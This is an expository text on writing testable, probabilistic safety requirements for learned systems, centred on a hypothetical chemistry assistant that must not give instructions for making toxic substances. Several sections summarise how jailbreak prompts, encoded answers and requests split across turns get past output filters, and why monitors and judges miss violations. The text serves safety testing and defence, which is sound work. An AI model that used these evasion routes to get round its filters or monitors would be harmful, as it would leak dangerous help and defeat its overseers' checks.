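# Writing machine learning safety requirements as probabilistic claims over specified inputs

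## Safety requirements and learned systems: the background

A safety requirement is a written condition that a system must meet for its risk to stay acceptable. Engineers have long written such conditions for aircraft, medical devices and railway signals, and testers check the finished system against them. Machine learning complicates this check because a learned component, such as the pedestrian detector in a car or the language model behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Some of its outputs will be wrong however well its developers train it. Car makers met this problem first, because no camera system detects every pedestrian. Safety requirements for a learned component therefore have to state how often it may go wrong, over which inputs, and how to test whether it stays within that limit.

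### Hazard, risk and requirement

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Safety engineers seldom aim for zero risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing, sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk. It also covers hazards from equipment that has no fault, such as a working camera whose software misreads the scene, and it names machine learning as a case where this matters. Similarly, a language model can print something dangerous when nothing in it has broken.

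The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements along with a way of testing each. Once they have built the system, they verify that it meets its specification and validate that it serves its safety purpose in real use. An infusion pump that delivers exactly the specified dose passes verification, but it fails validation if that dose is too high for children and the hospital treats children.

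"Requirement" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. NASA's checklist for writing good requirements reserves "shall" for requirements, "will" for statements of fact and "should" for goals. A requirement passes the checklist only if there is a way to measure whether the system meets it. The checklist lists "safe" as an unverifiable term, along with "adequate" and "robust". NASA also advises engineers to state what a product shall do and to avoid "shall not". A content restriction, meaning a rule that a model shall not output material of a stated kind, goes against that advice as worded.

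### Why a learned component has no complete specification

Verifying software means checking it against a specification. For a conventional brake controller, a programmer can write down what the controller shall do at each wheel speed, and a tester can check that it does. A learned system that detects people in images cannot be specified this way, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person.

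*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference between classical software and learned components to two properties. Data, rather than instructions, determine what a learned component does, and learning algorithms are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in them, whereas classical software is essentially deterministic. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, is based on the assumption that engineers specify each component's behaviour in full. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), using a training set as the specification breaks this assumption because any set of examples is incomplete. The paper gives the example "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?"

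More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because no one can collect every combination of inputs that a car's sensors might deliver. A specification made of data "will always be incomplete", in the words of the National Academies. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that the component responds to an input between two training examples roughly as those examples would suggest. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly. People also intend more than they manage to write down, a difference that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) call the "semantic gap" in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Developers often like that a learned component spares them from spelling everything out. But Hawkins and colleagues warn that this vagueness is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because developers must still show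 that the system controls those events.

Engineers can write a partial specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes that a safety requirement combine the strongest partial description of behaviour that engineers can manage with a separate specification of the training and test data. Even a crude partial description can be useful. For example, if every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, software can discard any "pedestrian" that is taller (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*).

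Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that because a complete list of correct outputs is infeasible for all but trivial applications, safety requirements must instead constrain the model's behaviour. These constraints may allow some bounded deviation from the truth on individual inputs. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is not specific enough to be such a constraint. Burton would have engineers add what counts as a pedestrian, how distant and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the system is no longer required to detect them, and how many misclassifications in a row the system can make before the car does something unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues give examples of requirements refined in this way: the component shall place a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position, and shall identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an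 accuracy of at least 0.93.

That last figure is a large improvement on "safe" because it can be measured, but the number alone is not enough. It does not distinguish an accuracy of 0.93 on daylight pictures of a quiet road from 0.93 on pictures taken at dusk outside a school, which is a different achievement.

Language models have the same gap. Acceptable answers to a chemistry question vary in wording and depth, and no developer could list them all. A content restriction is a partial specification in the sense above, because it rules out one kind of material and leaves almost everything else about the answer open.

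### How a language model produces an answer

A language model adds a source of variation that a pedestrian detector usually lacks. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token until the answer is complete.

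Suppose only two tokens are plausible at the start of an answer. One begins a refusal and has a score of 4; the other begins a set of instructions and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, about 1 answer in 21 begins with the instructions. At 0.5, this falls to about 1 in 400, and at zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. The model uses each chosen token when it computes the next scores, so one early token can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal or a set of instructions.

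In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open models. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A second model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Higher temperatures made the answers less stable. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 5.1% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero, where none would be expected, to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the labelling model.

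These models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the instability varied widely by type of request. Requests for copyrighted text accounted for much of it, while requests about self-harm nearly always got the same label. The percentages may not hold for larger models or for requests about chemistry. But any model that samples its answers can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a single refusal doesn't establish that the model will refuse again.

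### A chemistry assistant and two testers

A hypothetical homework assistant for chemistry students handles 2 million conversations a month. In 1% of them, or 20,000, the user seeks instructions for making one of a listed class of toxic substances. The hazard is that the assistant supplies the instructions. The developer's first draft of a requirement reads, "The assistant withholds knowledge of how to make the listed substances."

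The developer gives this sentence to two competent testers, a software tester and a chemist. The software tester writes 500 direct requests covering many substances and phrasings, sends each one once at temperature zero, and counts a violation whenever the answer contains no refusal. She finds none and passes the assistant. The chemist holds long conversations with the assistant, posing as a student with a lab report to finish. He asks for one step at a time, repeats each conversation ten times at the temperature that real users get, and reads the answers himself. He fails the assistant because several answers contain reaction conditions that a trained person could use, even though each of these answers opens with a polite refusal.

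Neither tester made a mistake. The draft does not define "knowledge", which could include the name of a reaction or only a complete procedure with quantities. It also does not specify whether the inputs are ordinary homework questions or deliberate attempts at extraction, how hard an attacker may try, or whether one bad answer in a thousand is a failure. Each tester had to fill these gaps, and those choices determined the verdict.

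Published results can vary similarly, even when the inputs and outputs are identical and only the judge differs. (A judge is the person, classifier or procedure that decides whether an output is a violation.) *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same answers from two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under the same attack. According to one judge, the HarmBench classifier, the attack succeeded on 4.4% of requests to Llama-2 and 1.9% to Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the ranking of the two models. The HarmBench classifier had missed most of Llama-3's fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

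The reversal calls for caution because six of the eight judges put the two models within a point of each other, and the HarmBench gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A human annotator also found little difference, 4.2% against 5.0%. Still, a team that had used only one of the two dissenting judges could have published either conclusion, depending on which judge it used. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more broadly that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity.

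### The form of a testable requirement

A requirement that the two testers could not read in opposite ways has this form:

> With confidence 1−α, the probability that judge J finds a violation is at most ε per unit u, for inputs from distribution D within domain O, against adversaries of class A.

| Part | Meaning | In the chemistry example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Input distribution: how likely each input is | The mix of conversations in which users seek the withheld instructions |
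| O | Operational design domain (ODD): the conditions under which the system is specified to work | For instance, text conversations in the homework product |
| A | Adversary model: an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget | For instance, a student with one account and a free evening |
| J | Judge | For instance, a chemist with a written definition of a violation |
| ε | Bound: the highest permitted violation rate | 1 in 1,000 |
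| u | Unit of exposure: the denominator of the rate | One conversation that seeks the withheld instructions |
| 1−α | Confidence level: how often the test procedure would give a correct bound if testers repeated it | For instance, 95% |

The core of this form comes from safety engineering. Burton begins with the condition that, for every input that meets the assumptions about the operating environment, the output meets the guarantees. Engineers cannot prove this for a realistic system, so Burton replaces it with a probabilistic condition. The new condition considers only inputs that meet the assumptions, weights each by how likely it is in the ODD, and requires the guarantees to hold for at least a stated share of their total weight. A share of 0.999 is equivalent to a bound ε of 0.001.

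Burton's condition pairs each input with one output. For a language model the sampling has to go in as well. Write v(x) for the probability that the assistant's answer to input x is a violation, and D(x) for the probability of that input. Leaving attackers aside, the violation rate is then

r = Σₓ D(x) · v(x)

and the requirement is r ≤ ε. Suppose that 99% of the conversations that seek the instructions never produce a violation, and that the remaining 1% produce one in every tenth attempt. The rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, exactly at the bound. A tester who tried each of the weak conversations once would see nothing wrong with nine out of ten of them. An attacker, for his part, does not draw inputs from D at all but searches for those where v(x) is high, which is why the form has a separate place for A.

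For the assistant, a bound of 1 in 1,000 over 20,000 conversations permits 20 violations a month. If violations occur only in those conversations, the developer can express the same allowance as 1 in 100,000 of all 2 million conversations. The two bounds can stop being equivalent when usage changes. If the share of users who seek the instructions doubled to 2%, the first bound would permit 40 violations a month, while the second would still permit 20.

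A bound of this kind also follows NASA's advice on wording, since "the assistant shall keep its violation rate at or below 1 in 1,000" states what the product shall do. Setting ε to zero would turn the requirement back into "never", which no finite number of tests can establish. Many people will still prefer zero because they are uncomfortable writing down a permitted violation rate.

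## Why a claim that a model never outputs something cannot be tested

Written as an absolute, the requirement for the chemistry assistant would read, "The assistant shall never output instructions for making a listed substance." No test result could show that the assistant meets this requirement, which sounds stricter than a bound of 1 in 1,000. A tester can only find violations of it. The argument has five steps, and each answers a reasonable objection.

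### "Never" covers every input and every random draw

A claim that a model never outputs a violation requires v(x), the probability that the answer to input x is a violation, to be zero for every x that anyone could type. The claim does not depend on the input distribution D, so an input that no student will ever send counts as much as the most common homework question. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats each output as the result of a prompt and a seed that fixes the random choices. A "never" claim covers every pair of prompt and seed.

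A manager who writes "never" may mean "not in normal use" or "so rarely that we won't see it". Both are sensible requirements, but they limit a rate without stating the limit, so the tester has to guess it. Running the model at temperature zero doesn't make a literal "never" testable. Each input should then have only one answer, but in Larsen's experiment some labels changed between runs even at that setting. Without such changes, the tester would still have to test every possible input.

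### Nobody can try them all

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer has 1,000 positions, a single prompt has (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible answers. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^26. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the answers as a tree that branches at every token, and notes that the tree's size doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Checking every answer is therefore no easier for a small model than for a large one with the same vocabulary.

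Software testers sort an ordinary program's inputs into classes that the program treats alike, and try a few from each class instead of trying every input. This works for a brake controller because the tester can read the line of code that sends every speed above some limit to the same instruction. A language model has no such line of code, so the tester has to find out by testing whether it treats two phrasings of a question alike.

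Nazeri and colleagues use a different shortcut. They count an answer as harmful once its opening is harmful, whatever follows, so a search that finds a harmful opening can skip all its continuations. This saves a lot of work when the aim is to show that a model breaks a rule. It doesn't help to show that the model never breaks the rule, because the search would then have to find no harmful openings, and so could not skip any continuations.

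### A failure refutes the claim, but a pass doesn't establish it

One confirmed violation refutes "never", but a test run without violations only makes high violation rates implausible. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 1 in 100,000 of the conversations that seek the instructions. A test of 1,000 such conversations would then show no violations about 99 times in 100. Yet with 20,000 such conversations a month, real users would get a violation about once every five months. A longer test rules out lower rates, but for any number of tests, a low enough rate above zero would probably produce no violations.

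A test that finds no forbidden outputs also covers only the inputs and settings that the tester used. When Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to one prompt, they found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.

Scientists accept general laws on finite evidence. Nobody has tested every piece of copper, for example, but physicists can explain why copper conducts, and their explanation applies equally to the untested pieces. No comparable theory connects a model's outputs on tested prompts to its outputs on untested ones.

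Even a refutation depends on the accuracy of the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000. In a test of 20,000 conversations with one answer each, it would raise about two false alarms, so an assistant that never broke the rule would probably fail. Someone has to confirm each reported violation before it can count against an absolute claim.

### The absolute claim is usually false

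The formula that turns scores into probabilities takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. Every token therefore has some chance of being selected at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero. If the forbidden instructions fit within the length limit, the assistant has a positive probability of printing them even in reply to an unrelated question, such as one about the boiling point of water.

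That probability may be extremely small. If each of 500 tokens had a chance of one in a million, the whole sequence would have a chance of 10^−3000. Computers also round very small numbers to zero. Nazeri and colleagues write more cautiously that the probability of a harmful output is "rarely exactly zero". Nobody needs to worry about an event with a chance of 10^−3000, but the absolute claim is false both of a model that would break the rule once in 10^3000 conversations and of one that breaks it every day. A developer therefore can't use the claim to choose between them.

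Many deployed systems don't sample from the full list of tokens, so some tokens have zero probability. Greedy decoding, the temperature-zero setting, leaves only one possible token at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. In the previous section's two-token example, a refusal had a score of 4 and a set of instructions had a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the refusal token has a probability of 0.953, which reaches the 0.95 threshold alone, so nucleus sampling reduces the other token's probability to exactly zero.

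This reply is right that the argument from the exponential fails, because truncated decoding makes some strings impossible for some inputs. But the zero probability holds only for that one input. If a slightly different wording narrowed the gap between the two scores from 3 to 2.9, the refusal token's probability would fall to 0.948 and the other token would be possible again. Truncation may make it true that a model never outputs a certain string, but confirming this would require the scores for every input, and there are too many inputs to check.

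### A content restriction forbids a meaning

The same instructions can be written in many wordings, in Portuguese, or as a table. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic restrictions, which depend on what a text means, from syntactic ones, which depend on patterns in the string. A misspelled word can get past a filter for that word and still be understood. So even a proof that the assistant can't output a million particular strings would not show that it can't give the instructions.

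If the judge is a computer program, the strings it flags form a definite set, so "the assistant never outputs anything the judge flags" is a precise claim. But a developer can make it true by running the judge on every answer and blocking whatever it flags. The measured violation rate is then zero, even if the judge misses half of the dangerous answers. A meaningful test needs a judge that is independent of the filter.

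### What the impossibility theorems add

The argument so far uses only counting and elementary probability. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about whether good enough training or a good enough filter could make a "never" claim true, even if testing couldn't confirm it. These theorems rest on assumptions that real systems meet to different degrees.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has a non-zero probability of showing. They score sentences from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) for a given behaviour, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

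P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well behaved one, and w is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Two conditions matter most. The average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after every prompt. P₋ must also stay distinguishable from P₊, meaning that each further sentence drawn from P₋ favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Then for any small δ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + δ, and its length in sentences is

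(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/δ) + log 4)

The prompt length depends on the weight w only through its logarithm, so training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With δ = 0.1, these values give a prompt of 1 to 7 sentences, even when the weight is about 1 in 10 trillion (a log(1/w) of 30). Greedy and nucleus decoding don't prevent this, because the prompt moves the whole distribution towards P₋.

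The theorem applies to the chemistry assistant only if the model's mixture contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt. The tiny probability that the exponential gives to every string is not enough. A model that has learned the relevant chemistry may well contain such a component, while a model that never learned it may not. Wolf and colleagues measured social attitudes such as agreeableness, and they used specially trained models as stand-ins for the components because nobody can extract the real ones. Their theorem also covers only the model, without a filter around it. It proves that a prompt eliciting the bad behavior exists but does not estimate how often anyone would write it. The theorem is therefore a reason to specify an adversary, but it is not direct evidence about the rate of bad outputs among ordinary students.

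Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that checks only a model's answer. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse. A filter that forbids a text must also forbid its coded forms, because the user can decode them. But any harmless text is the coded form of a forbidden one under some code, so the filter must forbid either every text or none.

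This proof works for answers of limited length, so it is closer to real systems than many impossibility results. However, it makes a strong assumption about codes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that existing models make mistakes when following instructions to use them, though they expect that tools for running programs could help. The proof also counts a text as forbidden if any code, however improbable, could give it a forbidden meaning. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read the user's messages as well as the answer. It shows that inspecting answers alone can't guarantee that no forbidden meaning gets through, but it doesn't establish how often one does.

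*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that limited computing time can prevent a filter from detecting harmful prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones, because only the model has time to open the puzzle.

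Developers often do use filters that need less computation than the model, so that part of the setting is realistic. The model itself is unrealistic, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, as in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw of this kind to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. That is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it isn't evidence about any particular assistant. They prove a similar result for filters that inspect answers, but only for cases where harm is hard to recognise, and a chemist can usually recognise a synthesis procedure.

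A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether a given string belongs to it. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model could output every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden strings and no others exists exactly when the set of forbidden strings is decidable. Some policies fail this condition, such as one that forbids every program that would perform a harmful action when run. Every filter for such a policy misjudges infinitely many strings.

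Real answers have a maximum length, however, and any finite set is decidable. A flawless filter for answers of up to 1,000 tokens therefore exists in principle, at least as a list too long to use in practice. A filter can also make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing permitted, although no general method constructs that filter when the policy is undecidable. For a rule that forbids outputs based on their meaning or effect, they recommend specifying the tolerable error rate (ε), the pattern of use (D) and the kind of attacker (A), as in the testable form.

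The problem gets worse when a model can run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for PSPACE-complete problems. Their proof does not cover a homework assistant that only writes text, but one that writes and runs code would be much closer to the agents they analyze.

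### Could a proof replace the tests?

Universal claims can also be established by proof. Mathematicians prove statements about all whole numbers without trying each one, and programmers have verified an entire operating-system kernel this way. The undecidability theorems rule out a single procedure that works for every program, but a proof about a particular program can still succeed.

Similar methods exist for neural networks. A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph. It calculates the range of values each layer can produce from the range of the layer before, then checks whether the final range excludes the forbidden result. These ranges include every value the network can produce on those inputs, but they can also include values it can't. Suppose two units both carry the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third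 unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges gets a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers, such overestimates can grow until the final range excludes nothing.

Nazeri and colleagues report that verification has made significant progress on simpler types of network. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Lumos* that, for language models, methods that analyse a network's internals fail to scale, lose too much precision and need weights that companies don't release. Earlier verification work mostly proved toy properties, such as stability when someone swaps in words from a fixed list.

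Even with faster computers, two further obstacles would remain to proving that a model never outputs something. A proof requires a formal definition of the prohibited output, and nobody has one for "instructions for making a toxic substance". The claim is also false for a model that samples from the full list of tokens, because any sequence of tokens has some chance of being sampled. A perfect verifier would correctly report that a violation is possible.

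Chaudhary and colleagues regard isolated failures as inevitable across such a large space of inputs, so they specify probabilities instead. One of their example specifications requires a response to be safe with a probability of at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. They call statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed systems, though they have an interest in that conclusion because they built a programming language for writing such specifications. But Nazeri and colleagues, who start from formal methods, also derive bounds on a probability, and only for one prompt at a time.

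### Absolute claims that hold

Some absolute claims can be enforced because a small conventional program makes them true, whatever the model does. The simplest such program reads each answer once from left to right and blocks it if it contains a word from a fixed list. Amer and colleagues include these filters among the cases where an exact guard exists. "No answer contains any of these 40 names" is then a claim about ordinary code, which engineers can specify and verify as they would a brake controller. But the filter is a poor way to restrict content, because it blocks an answer explaining why a listed substance is dangerous and allows a procedure that uses none of the names.

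A similar guarantee is possible for actions. If the assistant could order laboratory supplies, a monitor that checks every order before it goes out, and can block it, would enforce "the assistant never orders a listed reagent" exactly. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them. The guarantee fails if the assistant has another way to place orders.

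Developers can also restrict outputs to a grammar, an exact description of the permitted forms. Before sampling each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the grammar. Unlike the zeros from nucleus sampling, these don't depend on the model's scores, so they hold for every input. If a quiz mode permits only a number of up to four digits followed by a unit from a fixed list, no prompt can make it print a synthesis procedure. The limit on digits matters because a long enough number could encode one. A grammar with a free-text field brings back the original problem.

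An approved set of answers gives the strongest guarantee, because it covers what the answers mean. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system where the model only chooses among texts that people have already checked. With 5,000 approved answers and three minutes for each, a chemist could read the whole set in 250 hours. Any slot that the model fills with its own words would need a separate check. The guarantee also covers each answer only on its own, and checking every combination that a user might assemble could take an unreasonable amount of work. The main drawback is that the system is less useful, since a student whose question fits none of the 5,000 answers gets no help.

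## Defining the violation that is counted

The chemistry assistant's developer has a bound of 1 in 1,000 but has not yet defined what counts as a violation. The definition should be a rule for sorting finished conversations into violations and non-violations, clear enough that two chemists who apply it separately nearly always agree. We can write the rule as a function V, where V(c) = 1 if conversation c is a violation and V(c) = 0 if it isn't. For conversations with a single answer, v(x) in the earlier formula is the chance that V equals 1 when the input is x. A phrase such as "outputs instructions" is not a clear enough rule, because it leaves V undefined for the conversations that people will disagree about.

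### Containing, stating and helping

The developer's draft required the assistant to withhold "knowledge of how to make the listed substances". This requirement could mean that the model must not contain the knowledge, must not state it, or must not give a user practical help.

Whether a model contains some knowledge depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An answer can reveal that knowledge, but a model that refuses to answer may still have it. This matters most when a developer publishes the parameters, because other people can then retrain the model until it stops refusing. Users of the homework assistant receive only text, so a weaker claim about that text is enough for its developer.

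A chemist can tell whether the assistant states the knowledge by reading the text, but whether the text helps also depends on who reads it. A complete procedure may contain nothing new to a professional chemist, while one remark about a temperature may be all that a determined student lacked. To measure help directly, researchers would have to compare what people achieve with and without the assistant, which nobody can do for each conversation. It is more practical to count statements, choosing which ones to count so that they track help as closely as possible.

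Published evaluations define a violation differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, had people score answers on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. It counted partial compliance or higher as harmful, even if the instructions would fail in practice. It also cites earlier findings that many apparently successful attacks on language models produced invented or useless instructions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) has a judge compare each answer with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, so a confident but wrong answer fails the accuracy check. A model that makes up bad chemistry would therefore look less safe on the audit's scale than on this check.

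### A definition, and four hard cases

For the assistant, a workable definition could start from a confidential reference sheet. Chemists list the critical items for each substance, meaning the steps and conditions without which a trained person would fail. The rule is then:

> A conversation is a violation if the assistant's messages in it, taken together, correctly state or confirm at least one critical item for a listed substance.

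"Confirm" is there because a user can propose a step and ask whether it is right.

A conversation with a partly correct answer counts as a violation if the answer contains at least one correct critical item, however many errors surround it. A fluent answer with no correct critical item doesn't count. This means that a model that complies with the request but gets the chemistry wrong will look safe until an upgrade improves its chemistry. A developer who worries about this can count attempted compliance as a separate event.

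Every item on the sheet counts, even if it is already public. With an exemption for public facts, the judge would have to search the literature for every answer. An assistant that gathers scattered facts into one procedure also saves the user most of the work. The chemists instead decide what to exclude when they write the sheet, leaving out whatever an ordinary course textbook contains.

**Fragments spread over several turns.** The phrase "taken together" covers a student who asks for one step per message. If he opens a new conversation for each step, the rule still works as long as one of the steps is a critical item by itself. It fails when every step is routine laboratory work and only the combination reveals the procedure. The chemists can list such combinations as items, but the developer would then have to count per user over, say, a month, and a user who split the steps between two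 accounts would still go uncounted.

A polite refusal that leaks a key step, such as the one condition that matters, is a violation because the rule ignores the tone of an answer. A later apology or correction doesn't cancel the violation. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) handles such answers by asking its judge separately whether the answer refuses and whether it provides operationally useful harmful content. The study also ran a fixed-string detector, which labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

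The rule gives every violation the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70, and some leaked items are similarly worse than others. To account for these differences, a developer can count violations of each severity separately and set a bound for each.

### Which misses matter at a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), at Bosch and the University of York, had to make similar choices for a car approaching a crossing. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* begins with the rule that the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing. A detector will miss a pedestrian in some video frame on almost every drive, but most of these misses don't matter. The person may be far from the road, or the detector may find them again a thirtieth of a second later.

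The study therefore defines the event more narrowly. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within one metre of it. It shall place each of them within 50 centimetres of their actual position, and shall not miss any of them in more than 1 frame out of 5. The 50-metre distance comes from an estimate of how far a car at 60 km/h needs to stop comfortably if it loses about 20 km/h each second. (Steady braking at that rate would stop the car in about 25 metres, so the figure seems to include a margin that the paper doesn't explain.) The frame limit comes from the rest of the system, in which the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the component that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame.

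A miss rate per frame doesn't determine how often the detector breaks this limit. Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, about 8% of five-frame sequences contain two or more of them. If the misses come in long runs, the same 10% could mean the detector misses the person for three consecutive seconds out of thirty.

Gauerhof and colleagues set out to write precise requirements, but they measured a different event from the one they had specified. They measured a rate per pedestrian and image. Their detector's miss rate, averaged over several settings, was 29% for people at least 50 pixels tall in the picture and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They couldn't check the 1-in-5 limit because they had no access to a pipeline that would produce the evidence.

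### The unit of exposure

The same difficulty arises when a developer measures violations per answer and writes the bound per conversation. Suppose that a conversation has eight answers and that each has the same probability p of breaking the rule. If the answers are independent, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

which is close to 8p when p is small. A bound of 1 in 1,000 conversations then allows about 1 in 8,000 answers. But a user who gets one critical item will probably get the next one too. In the extreme case, where all eight answers break the rule or none does, 1 in 1,000 conversations is also 1 in 1,000 answers. The conversion depends on how violations cluster, so it is safer to measure in the unit in which the bound is written.

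Converting a rate into a number per day is easier, because the expected number is the rate times the exposure. At one violation per million queries and a million queries a day, the developer should expect one violation a day. This doesn't mean one every day. If queries are independent, the chance of at least one violation on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

so about 37% of days have none, and about 26% have two or more.

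The assistant's bound allows 20 violations a month, or about one every 36 hours. At exactly that rate, the chance of a month without any violation is about 2 in a billion. A manager who reads "1 in 1,000" as "practically never" should see both figures before signing. A user who makes 50 independent attempts, each in a new conversation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, has about a 5% chance of causing at least one.

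### The judge as a measuring instrument

A chemist can't read 2 million conversations a month, so the developer will probably use a language model as the judge. Like a smoke detector, it makes errors in both directions. Its sensitivity s is the share of true violations that it flags, and its false alarm rate f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If r is the true violation rate, then

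observed rate = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Suppose the true violation rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge is excellent, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The observed rate is then 0.0000095 + 0.00099999, or about 1 in 1,000. That is about a hundred times the true rate, and nearly all the counted violations are false alarms.

Solving the equation for r gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

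r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction works well for common events. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it on a scan for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, and the share with flaws moved only from 26.1% to 26.5%. For rare events, the correction depends on knowing f almost exactly. If the developer in the example took f to be 0.0009 when it was really 0.001, the corrected rate would be eleven times the true rate. If they took f to be 0.0011, the corrected rate would be negative. People would have to check about 40 million harmless conversations to estimate f with a standard error of 5 in a million. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because their s − f is close to zero.

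Counting only the 20,000 conversations that seek the instructions reduces the relative error. The permitted rate among them is 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the same judge would report about 1.95 in 1,000. That is about twice the true rate, a much more manageable error than a factor of a hundred.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn this equation into a test. They estimate s and f from a small set of conversations labelled by people, then use f + (s − f) · ε to calculate the rate the judge should report if the true violation rate equals the bound ε. This rate is the threshold, which they lower to allow for errors in the estimates. With 20,000 judged conversations and 1,000 harmless ones labelled by people, their formula at a 5% error level lowers the assistant's threshold from 1.95 to about 0.2 in 1,000. The judge's false alarm rate alone exceeds that, so even an assistant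 with no violations would normally fail. Such an assistant would need more than 4,000 labelled harmless conversations to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

Human review is a simpler fix. In a month with 2 million conversations and 20 violations, the judge in the example flags 19 of the violations and about 2,000 harmless conversations. A chemist who spends three minutes on each flagged conversation can check them all in about 100 hours. If she makes no mistakes, her review removes all the false alarms and keeps the 19 violations, but it can't recover the one the judge missed.

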